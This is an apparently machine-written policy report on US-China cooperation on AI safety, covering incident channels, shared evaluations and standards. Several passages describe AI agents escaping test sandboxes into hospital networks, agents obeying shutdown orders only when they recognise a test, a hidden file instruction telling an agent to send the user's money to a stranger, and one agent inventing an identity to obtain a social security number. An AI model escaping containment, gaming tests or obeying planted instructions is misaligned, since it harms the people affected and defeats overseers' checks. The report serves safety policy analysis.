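Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables the patient admissions system. No public text settles the points marked "undecided".

1. The company's engineers notice strange traffic and shut the agent down. They aren't sure whether it has left copies of itself elsewhere. Undecided: whether the company must tell the US government, and how soon.
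2. An American official learns that the agent entered a foreign medical network, but not that ambulances are being turned away. Under Triolo's trigger the official would send a warning at once, while under Chan's the official might wait for evidence of harm. Undecided: the threshold, and whether a suspicion is enough.
3. The official contacts Beijing in the middle of the Chinese night. Undecided: which office answers, and whether its staff can reach a hospital in another city without going through several ministries.
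4. The first notice gives the time, the addresses the agent used, the systems it touched and a way to block it, and adds that the whole thing was an accident. Undecided: what a notice must contain, and whether the sender has to provide updates.
5. The hospital's technicians ask how the agent got in. It used an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals also run. If Washington explains the flaw, Chinese hackers could exploit it, and if it refuses, other Chinese hospitals stay exposed. Undecided: who may release such details, and what the recipient may do with them.
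6. Chinese investigators have to decide whether to believe the American account, since an attacker would also call it an accident. Undecided: whether they may ask for the company's records.

The company could partly solve the problem at the fifth step by telling the software's maker about the flaw and sending the hospital instructions for fixing it, without describing the attack. This would still take time, and an expert could work out some of the attack from the fix.

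The hospital might also discover the agent first. Beijing would then ask Washington whether an American system was responsible, and an official who had heard nothing from the company could say only that he did not know. That would sound like evasion to a suspicious listener. The same problem would arise if the countries were reversed, so each government has an interest in the other's domestic reporting rules.

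A working channel can still fail for political reasons. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since. Triolo thinks an AI channel could be useful in periods of tension. That would require both governments to stop suspending contacts in protest.

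### Did the unofficial talks help?

Scientists and former officials discussed many of these questions before their governments did. Leading Chinese and Western AI researchers meet and sign joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in Britain in October 2023. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. Guest and Williams note that the signatories included people from AI companies in China, whose leaders had said less in public about catastrophic risks than leaders of American companies had.

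The Singapore Consensus of 2025 was more technical. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on research priorities for AI safety. These cover assessing a system's risks, building systems that can be trusted, and controlling them after release. Both documents are examples of coordination, since neither set up joint work.

The best evidence that unofficial (Track II) talks influenced official ones comes from military matters. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track II meetings on military AI, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the 2024 nuclear statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that subject. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, said that after China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used Track II meetings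 to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated the details through official channels.

Beran's account is stronger than Shanahan's because she was in government at the time and describes how the ideas travelled, whereas he credits meetings that he attended. But Beran is not neutral either, since she will soon be president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues. Bessent also chose the committee as the audience for his November speech.

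It is harder to show that the scientists' statements had any such effect. In 2024 Guest and Williams recommended that Track II participants compare how developers assess and test models before release, because they could do so without revealing secrets. Bessent proposed much the same exchange between governments two and a half years later. He may have got the idea from this kind of work, but testing before release was common by then, and his officials could have thought of it themselves. The phrase "human control" is even weaker evidence, because almost everyone who writes about AI safety uses it.

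Unofficial talks also depend on governments that are willing to listen. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration takes less interest in the talks than earlier administrations did. China, for its part, did not respond well when American AI companies called in September for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI. Scott Kennedy, who runs unofficial talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said they can "buy time" and prepare for official contacts but can't replace leadership.

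### Is this as far as relations allow?

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, citing China's belief that it can still catch up. Center also expects no grand treaty. He doubts Beijing will put AI risks above its geopolitical ambitions, and suspects it may welcome an American slowdown while Chinese companies keep selling their models around the world. He would look for narrow areas where both countries' security is at stake, and "test, press and verify" whatever China agreed to.

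A Chinese official could make a similar case about the United States. Washington extended its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the day after the summit Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that America must stay ahead. On 30 September, the US defence secretary had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. These actions break no agreement, but they give Beijing grounds to doubt that the talks will restrain American policy.

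Others think the two sides can go further. Sisson expects no breakthrough, but says that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start by having each side explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home, which requires no concessions. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" during several unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Shanahan has noticed that his Chinese counterparts, who still regard their country as the underdog, now say that AI is too important not to discuss.

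Even Center sees some progress since Geneva. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, the leadership talks about them a little more openly, and China now has several capable models, which he thinks has given it confidence. This last point partly answers McGuire. A country that has nearly caught up may be less willing to accept limits, but it also has less reason to fear that safety talks are meant to keep it behind.

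So far McGuire's view fits the content of the agreements better. According to War on the Rocks, the September arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. Shenzhen added a promise about military decisions, but only the American side has described it. The frequency of contact gives more support to Sisson's view, since the two governments went from one AI meeting in 2024 to three summits that covered AI in 2026. Her case would be much stronger if the two countries exchanged practice notices about an invented incident, because their officials would first have to agree on who sends them, who answers and what they contain.

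## Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models. Officials preparing the exchange will have to decide what to share. Sharing a checklist for running a fair test would reveal little, but sharing the test itself might help the other side train a better hacking model. Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed method for deciding this. They describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety, then judge how serious each would be in four areas of research.

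### The four risks

Joint work might advance the global frontier, making the best AI models anywhere more capable as a side effect. A government could object to this even if both partners gained equally, because it wanted the gain for itself or thought nobody should have the new ability yet. The second objection would also be a reason not to do the research alone.

Joint research might help a rival more than it helps one's own country. The rival could make better use of the results, or gain knowledge and equipment during the project. This worries the leading country most, because a rival can erase its lead just by matching today's best model.

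A project can also expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's design and defenses.

Finally, a hostile partner might use the project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor in software that both sides will use, giving itself secret access. It could also use shared computers for something its partner never agreed to.

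### Why safety research can make models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a capability externality. Engineers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x). The reward model predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The engineers then train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

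This procedure works with whatever preferences people have, so it can train a model to write better code or refuse to help bomb-makers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, adds that the method can promote Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as freedom and equality.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, can help a rival indirectly. Its main purpose is to let people check how a model works and whether it is safe to use. But RAND notes that discoveries in this field have occasionally inspired new designs that made AI systems more efficient but no safer. Suppose researchers find that a model spells names consistently because one small part of the network looks back to where each name last appeared. An engineer might then design a part that does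 the same job with less computation. Such designs are most useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are because of American export controls. Joint research on interpretability could therefore help China more than the United States, even if both sides learned the same things.

RAND also worries that safety research could encourage riskier uses of AI, even if it did nothing for capability, just as seatbelts and brakes can encourage people to drive faster. American officials decided against giving Pakistan the locks for nuclear weapons that they had shared with the Soviet Union, partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to launch. A Chinese general who trusted his AI systems more might similarly use them in more dangerous places.

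The brakes argument is too broad if applied generally, because it would count against making any rival safer, including the Soviet Union, where RAND considers the sharing a success. The capability argument is stronger, but mainly for unpublished research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been public for years and Chinese companies use it, so Americans would protect very little by refusing to discuss the basic method. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most American secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. It advises Washington to concentrate on non-technical subjects.

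### How a test can become a training target

In a typical test of hacking skill, engineers put an AI agent in a mock computer network and hide a string of text on a machine that the agent can reach only by breaking in. A program then checks whether the agent found the string. Reinforcement learning can use the same network and program. The agent makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. A country that shares the network and scoring program with a rival therefore also gives it an environment for training AI agents to hack. RAND makes this argument about cyber evaluations in general.

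Many tests for biological danger consist of questions with expert answers, such as why an experiment with a virus failed, and a developer could train a model directly on those answers. An uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it, is much harder to reuse for training because each attempt may take a person days or weeks.

Even a test too small to train on can be useful to a rival. An engineer with two versions of a model can run the test to see which is better at hacking, then keep developing that one. Bucknall and colleagues also point to elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Telling early language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Testers still find the instruction useful, and some developers have since built it into their products.

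A rival gains less from a shared test if it could have built the test itself. Chinese engineers can build mock networks, so they would gain little from an ordinary one. They would gain more from a test that contained rare expertise, such as a realistic model of a water company's control system or questions written by scientists who have worked on biological defence. These tests would also be the most useful to a government for understanding the dangers it fears.

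### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues assess the four risks for cooperation on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification includes research into ways to check how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computers. The table gives the ratings and the main reasons for them.

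| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: mostly checks claims and doesn't improve systems | Minimal: partners can check only properties they already know about | Minimal to moderate: work on hardware may reveal details of chips | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance |
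| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what both know | Minimal: partners can leave out national security | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states may push their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can speed up other research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use them too, but might be noticed | Moderate: may reveal details of existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or plant a backdoor |
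| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: they measure systems, but elicitation can improve them a little | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns elicitation techniques | Moderate: cyber and weapons tests need secret expertise | Minimal to moderate: access to a model creates openings, though probably not unnoticed ones |

No rating is higher than moderate, and infrastructure is rated worst. The authors consider verification and protocols the easier subjects but don't advise against the other two. At an unofficial meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics had already proposed joint research on verification. RAND would be more cautious about verification because it is a technical subject, but RAND and the authors both favour protocols. For example, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other any software.

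The method has weaknesses. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, expressed in words, with no rule for combining them. The authors don't check the ratings against past projects to see whether risks rated "minimal" stayed minimal. Each area is also so broad that differences within it can be larger than differences between areas. Infrastructure, for example, includes both Britain's testing software, Inspect, which anyone can download, and a shared computing cluster, which would give Chinese researchers the kind of chips that American rules are meant to keep from them.

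Several of the low ratings also depend on the partners avoiding the dangerous parts of their subject. Protocols are safe as long as nobody includes sensitive security practices, and verification is safe as long as nobody uncovers properties of a model that its developers didn't know about. Almost any area has a harmless part, so the ratings partly measure how easy it is to find. The four risks are therefore more useful for judging a particular project than for ranking whole fields.

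### A shutdown test and a hacking test

In one hypothetical project, American and Chinese researchers test whether AI agents obey an instruction to shut down. They give an agent a long job, such as sorting ten thousand files, and halfway through they tell it to stop. They record whether it stops, finishes the job first, or interferes with the program meant to stop it.

This test would hardly advance the frontier, because finding out that a model ignores orders doesn't make it more capable. A fix might make agents easier to sell, but both sides would benefit. The rival gains no obvious military advantage, although the research might interest an army that wants its drones to ignore false orders to stop. The test involves little information from outside AI. The most serious problem is that a dishonest partner could train its model to stop only when it recognises the test, then use the good score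 to reassure the other side. Each side could reduce this risk by keeping some of its test tasks secret.

In the second project, researchers test how well a model can attack a hospital's computer network. A difficult, realistic test would give developers everywhere a target, so it might advance the frontier somewhat. The project would help the weaker side more if the stronger one revealed the tools and prompts that get the best performance out of its model. It could also expose real hospitals' defenses or unfixed software flaws. A hostile partner with access to a model without its usual safeguards could use it for real attacks. On Bucknall and colleagues' scale, the hacking test would probably be moderate or worse on three of the four risks, while the shutdown test would be close to minimal on most.

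The verdict on both projects also depends on what the partners share.

| What the partners share | Shutdown test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: what to test and what counts as failure | Safe | Mostly safe if they stay general |
| Methods: how to run and score the test | Safe, with some tasks kept private | Safe for record-keeping and statistics, unsafe for attack tasks and elicitation tools |
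| Scores | Useful, though perhaps embarrassing | Detailed scores reveal offensive strength, while a simple "above the agreed limit" reveals less |
| Access to each other's models | Risky, because a partner could copy the model's abilities from its answers | Probably unacceptable |

Two governments could therefore cooperate on the risks of AI hacking without sharing any attacks. They could agree that a model has crossed a danger line if it can take over a hospital network without human help. Each would test its own models in private and tell the other if one crossed the line. Neither could be sure that the other was honest, but both would have to think about what they would do when a model crossed it.

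Organisations with no rival to worry about already sort information in roughly this way, and rivals will need such rules even more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that companies publish the research question behind a biology test but reserve private datasets and specific weaknesses of the model for the most restricted tier. It adds that some items may change tiers depending on the results, because a test that finds nothing alarming is easier to discuss. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends describing metrics, datasets and procedures openly while withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some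 kinds of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

Access to models is the hardest item to share, because greater access allows better testing but also makes a model easier to steal. Testers who can examine or retrain a model may find abilities they would miss if they could only type questions. The dispute over distillation has made even question-only access awkward. An American company that accuses Chinese firms of copying its models by training on the models' answers is unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory ask thousands of questions for free.

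### How governments have tested models together

A group of government testing bodies, formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run the largest joint tests so far. According to the UK government, it adopted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. China is not among the ten members listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

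An early joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025, tested agents. Britain led the part on hacking skill, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025).

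*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other part, led by Singapore, which tested whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The researchers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as getting a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to email someone when several people in the address book had the same name.

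The agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it. It passed the others by doing the innocent job without causing harm or, if the task was ambiguous, by asking for clarification. Depending on the language, the larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of its tasks and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. In the previous exercise, which involved only conversation, the best results were about 99 per cent. The models and topics were different, so the comparison is rough, but agents seem harder to make safe than chatbots.

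Agents also failed if they refused an innocent request or couldn't work their tools on an ambiguous task, so these pass rates don't show that most failures were dangerous. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The researchers ran each task only once per model and language, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

The exercise was more informative about methods. People and two other AI models marked the results, and the models disagreed with the people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and language. The AI markers were usually too lenient. For example, they mistook a task telling the agent to move money from stolen accounts for a harmless request. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the people. If American and Chinese officials ran a similar test, the choice of marker could change the result,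 so they would be wise to have people from both countries mark the same records under rules agreed beforehand.

Some agents also noticed that they were being tested. One invented an identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, then warned that people should use such "simulations" responsibly. Joint shutdown tests would face the same problem, because an agent that recognises a test may obey only during the test.

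Judged against the four risks, the Singapore-led part was designed cautiously, even though the participants were all friendly. A rival could have taken part in most of it without learning a secret. It used mostly public sets of tasks, its tools only imitated real actions, and the published report doesn't name the models. Singapore ran the main tests on its own software and sent the results to the others to mark. France and South Korea ran variations on models of their choice. The Koreans found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones. The only exception, in the fraud tasks, may have been a marking error.

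#### Where China fits in

Chinese researchers take part in work alongside the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an updated list of research priorities after a meeting in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors, who took part as individuals, include people from Alibaba, Huawei, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Chinese government think tank, as well as from Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

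The document describes some safety research as an "area of mutual interest", including certain ways of checking claims, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange even though they compete. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, though they were less enthusiastic about evaluations. The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bucknall contributed to both and Mindermann is an author of both.

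Chinese membership of the network would be harder to arrange. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, writes that the US member will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". RAND pointed out in January 2025 that China had no single official counterpart to the American institute, but thought this need not be an obstacle because several Chinese institutions did similar work.

China can learn from the network without joining it. In 2026 the members published their first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI, it covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, keep records and improve elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues considered elicitation especially sensitive, but the members evidently thought that general advice about it was safe to share with everyone, including Chinese engineers. Because the guide is already public, Bessent's officials could begin their exchange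 with it and ask their counterparts for a Chinese equivalent without revealing anything new.

### Do the ratings still hold in 2026?

Bucknall and colleagues published their ratings in April 2025. Since then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have come close to the best closed models. Casper and Mindermann put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

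A smaller gap between American and Chinese AI can make the risk of helping China more than the United States look either lower or higher. Chinese developers have less left to learn, so most joint work would teach them little. But Americans who believe that whichever country leads at a decisive moment will gain a lasting advantage would guard the remaining months of their lead more closely. The two views differ largely over how fast AI will improve, which the four-risk framework can't settle.

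Open models give Americans a direct interest in how safe Chinese developers make their models before release. Nobody can recall an open model, users can remove many of its safeguards by retraining it, and criminals in Ohio can use a model from Hangzhou. Open models also make access unequal. An American institute can download a Chinese open model and test it without asking anyone, while Chinese testers need permission to examine the inside of a closed American one. Chinese officials could reasonably complain that the terms of cooperation left only their companies' models open to inspection.

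Filtering training data is a promising subject for shared research. Casper and Mindermann describe it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after a model's release, since a model that was never trained on a dangerous text has not learned its contents. They propose shared filters that would keep weapons-related material out of every developer's data. But a filter that recognises dangerous biology papers can also be used to find them, so for the most dangerous material it would be safer to exchange advice on building filters than a finished filter.

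The other change is that AI agents have broken into real systems. The attack on Hugging Face began in a safety exercise, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Bucknall and colleagues consider harm that a hostile partner might do during joint work, but they have no separate category for tests that go wrong when both partners are honest. If American and Chinese researchers ran the hacking test together and the agent escaped into a bank's network in Seoul, the Koreans would want to know who was responsible, and each partner might suspect the other of releasing the agent on purpose. Accidental harm should be added as a fifth risk. Including it would considerably raise the estimated risk of the hacking test. It would also slightly raise that of the shutdown test, because an agent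 that resists being switched off might also try to escape.

How to build a test environment that an agent can't escape is a low-risk subject to share, and the same incidents have made it much more valuable. Good rules might require testers to cut the internet connection, use only fake passwords and keep the records where the agent can't change them. Such rules don't make a model more capable or reveal much about any particular laboratory. The Chinese authorities have the same worry. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models breaking out of test environments and deceiving their evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to watch a model in training, so a Chinese company could accept the shared rules in full and still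 refuse to let foreigners check whether it followed them.

### Are the safe subjects the least useful ones?

A sceptic could object that this method selects subjects because they are harmless, and that harmless subjects are often unimportant. The governments are talking because they fear AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons, but those are the subjects on which they can share least. Protocols get the best ratings because they contain what everybody already knows, so experts gain little from sharing them.

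The objection is correct for biology, because neither government can learn from an agreement on record-keeping whether the other's newest model could help someone design a virus. The most informative tests will probably stay secret even if relations improve, and each country will have to run them alone.

It is weaker on other subjects, because safety often depends less on new discoveries than on whether people use the old ones. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The early nuclear locks are another example, since their value to the Americans came from the Soviet Union fitting them. Similarly, a routine rule about isolating test environments would be very useful if it stopped the next AI agent from escaping.

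The United States could also learn from China on some of the safe subjects, such as incident reporting. According to RAND, all three of China's existing AI regulations in January 2025 required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to do it. Chinese regulators know which reports companies file late and which definitions they argue about. They could share that experience with Americans who are trying to set up an incident channel, without discussing any AI model.

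RAND gives another reason to start with modest work. It attributes the successful sharing of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts, and says the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, where conditions were otherwise favourable. Two or three nuclear cases can't prove a general rule. But if an American and a Chinese engineer have spent a year comparing how agents respond to a shutdown order, each will at least know whom to call when a more dangerous model appears, and how carefully the other keeps records.

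## Could China and the West agree on technical standards for AI?

A technical standard can set out in writing how to test an AI system and what counts as passing. Without an agreed definition of stopping, for example, engineers can't properly compare how AI agents respond to a shutdown order. An agent that finishes its current file before it halts might pass in Shanghai and fail in San Francisco. A standard might give the agent ten seconds to stop, require 200 trials and list what the testers must record. Most standards are voluntary, though a law, a contract or a large customer can make one hard to avoid.

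Chinese and Western engineers have written AI standards together for years. Their governments probably can't agree on a full list of AI risks, but they could agree on smaller things, such as a form for reporting incidents.

### How the joint committee works

Most international AI standards come from a committee called SC 42. Two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded it in 2017. Its members are national standards institutes, with one vote per country. China's institute is a government agency, while the American one is a private non-profit. The EU has no vote, but Germany, France and other member states each have one. Most delegates are engineers from companies, universities and research institutes, who speak for their country's standards institute.

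The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. The Americans had nominated its chairman, Wael William Diab, who worked for Huawei. Either side choosing that arrangement today seems unlikely.

Suppose the Chinese institute proposes a standard for AI incident records. Work begins if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least five promise to send experts. A working group writes a draft, collects comments from the national institutes and revises the text. The institutes then vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If the only votes come from 40 participating members, a draft with 29 votes for and 11 against fails, because 11 is more than a quarter of 40. Votes against count only if they come with technical reasons. The process often takes two or three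 years.

Neither China nor the United States alone can force a standard through this committee or block one. European institutes could block one if enough of them voted together. A delegate who dislikes a draft for political reasons has to find a technical objection to it, which probably keeps some political disputes out of the committee's discussions.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, lets companies join and draft standards, but only governments can vote. Its technical recommendations are mostly voluntary, though poorer countries without large standards institutes often rely on them. The ITU suits China's stated preferences. In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over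 Risks* (2026). American officials tend to prefer bodies in which companies have more influence.

### Chinese, European and American standards in 2026

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, as the country's most influential AI standards body. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years. The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise when people apply it, and secondary effects on society. New appendices include one on managing AI agents.

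The framework is guidance, but companies have reasons to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, described it in an interview as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

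The EU starts with a law, the AI Act, which sets out duties in general terms. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write "harmonised standards" that turn these duties into engineering requirements. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has used a voluntary code of practice instead.

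In the United States, the main body writing AI standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In February 2026, NIST's AI centre started an initiative on standards for AI agents. China and the United States are therefore working on the same subject at the same time, which is usually when drafts are easiest to compare.

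The international committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China has adopted it as a national standard, but European drafters still started a separate one for the AI Act. ISO's general definition of risk covers any uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, such as a possible lawsuit, while the AI Act covers harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives very well and still neglect risks to people.

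### Two sets of rules for testing before release

A 2024 TC260 standard, TC260-003, and the EU's code of practice both call on developers to test a model before releasing it. The Chinese text, which later became the basis for a national standard, is unusually exact. A chatbot's provider must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and reviewers must find at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable in a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set of questions, which it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which it should answer.

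The European code lets each developer set its own risk limits. A company that signs it has to set these limits in advance, test the model against them and usually bring in outside evaluators. METR, an American testing organisation, based its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the code and left sections blank for each company to fill in.

| Point | TC260-003 | EU code of practice | Do they match? |
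|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required | Required of signatories | In substance |
| Pass mark | Fixed percentages | Limits set by the developer | No |
| Main subject | What a chatbot writes, including breaches of "core socialist values" | Weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Mostly in wording |
| Unnecessary refusals | Limited to 5 per cent | No fixed limit | No |

The word "safety" makes China and the West look closer than they are, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and can also cover political security. Chinese and European officials could agree that every chatbot needs a "safety test" and then test for different things, such as insults to the state in China and bomb-making advice in Europe.

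The newer Chinese framework is closer to the European code in substance. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or control. An expert from a Chinese government institute said the framework's approach to testing combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

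Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on transparency to users, which both NIST's framework and TC260-003 treat as giving people information about the system they are using. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before President Trump repealed the Biden order on AI that supplied much of the American material. Similar concerns also don't prove that two delegations would agree on the same wording.

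The Chinese framework contains passages that no American delegation would accept. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points out that the framework classes supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI. The framework's principles for trustworthy AI also include a right not to be forced to take sides. Chinese drafters could fairly reply that a hospital whose AI system can't get spare chips does have a safety problem. But a shared standard would have to leave out the dispute over export controls.

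### The proposals of November 2026

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains the most detailed recent proposals for connecting the two systems. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event hosted by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the paper.

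Everyone who wrote the paper works for a Chinese university or institute or for the conference itself. The wider list of contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, an expert from the British Standards Institution and several European academics, but none of the leading American AI developers. The paper doesn't represent any government's position, so it is best read as a sign of what well-connected Chinese experts consider reasonable.

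They propose shared rules for describing test conditions and results, common fields for incident reports, joint exercises and specialist contact points across borders. The two sides would first exchange methods and only later consider accepting each other's results. That order makes sense because a regulator who accepts a foreign test without understanding it is relying on trust that doesn't exist yet.

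The paper also rates the preparedness of 24 countries. It finds fairly stable arrangements for writing standards in 16 of them, but for reporting incidents and near misses in only six, and for cross-border notices and exercises in only seven. These ratings are the writers' own, based on public documents, but they suggest that most governments have people who could write an incident standard and few people who have practised using one.

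### What would an incident record contain?

An incident record is the most promising candidate for a shared standard, partly because the definitions are already similar. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. This closely resembles the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that doesn't include China. The paper also cites the OECD's work on common reporting fields.

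Chinese and Western officials would disagree about what counts as an "infringement of rights". A European official might report a police camera that misidentified a protester, while a Chinese official might think it had worked as intended. A shared record could be limited to physical injury, damage to essential services, financial loss and unauthorised access to computers. This would leave out people whom an AI system had treated unfairly, so each country's domestic rules would still have to cover them.

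The definition also misses events that nearly caused harm. An agent that escapes from a test and is caught ten minutes later has injured nobody, but the other government might very much like to know. A severity scale can deal with this by starting at zero. Nuclear regulators have used a common scale since 1990, with seven levels and a "level 0" for minor deviations, and both American and Chinese plants fit on it. A first scale for AI might have four levels:

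- Level 0: the system did something dangerous, but caused no harm outside the test.
- Level 1: one organisation suffered harm that it can repair.
- Level 2: people were hurt, an essential service stopped working, or the harm crossed a border.
- Level 3: people died, or the harm is spreading and the operator can't stop it.

These levels measure what has already happened, while the five risk grades that OhmyNews finds in the Chinese framework appear to classify risks in advance. Negotiators would have to keep the two scales separate, since "level 2" could otherwise mean a moderately risky product to one side and a hospital shutdown to the other.

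A minimal record could fit on one page. The example entries are for the invented case of the runaway agent in the Chengdu hospital.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and version | Case 14, first notice |
| Times (UTC) | Agent entered the network at 16:05, company noticed at 17:20 |
| Certainty | Entry confirmed, extent of damage unknown |
| What happened | An AI agent left its test environment and entered an outside network |
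| Type of system | Agent with internet access (naming the model is optional) |
| Who is affected | One hospital in Chengdu, perhaps others |
| Harm and severity | Admissions system down, provisional level 2 |
| Is it still going on? | Agent shut down, copies possible |
| How to contain it | Block the listed addresses and reset the listed accounts |
| Who may see this | Both governments and the hospital |
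| Contact and next update | Duty engineer, within four hours |

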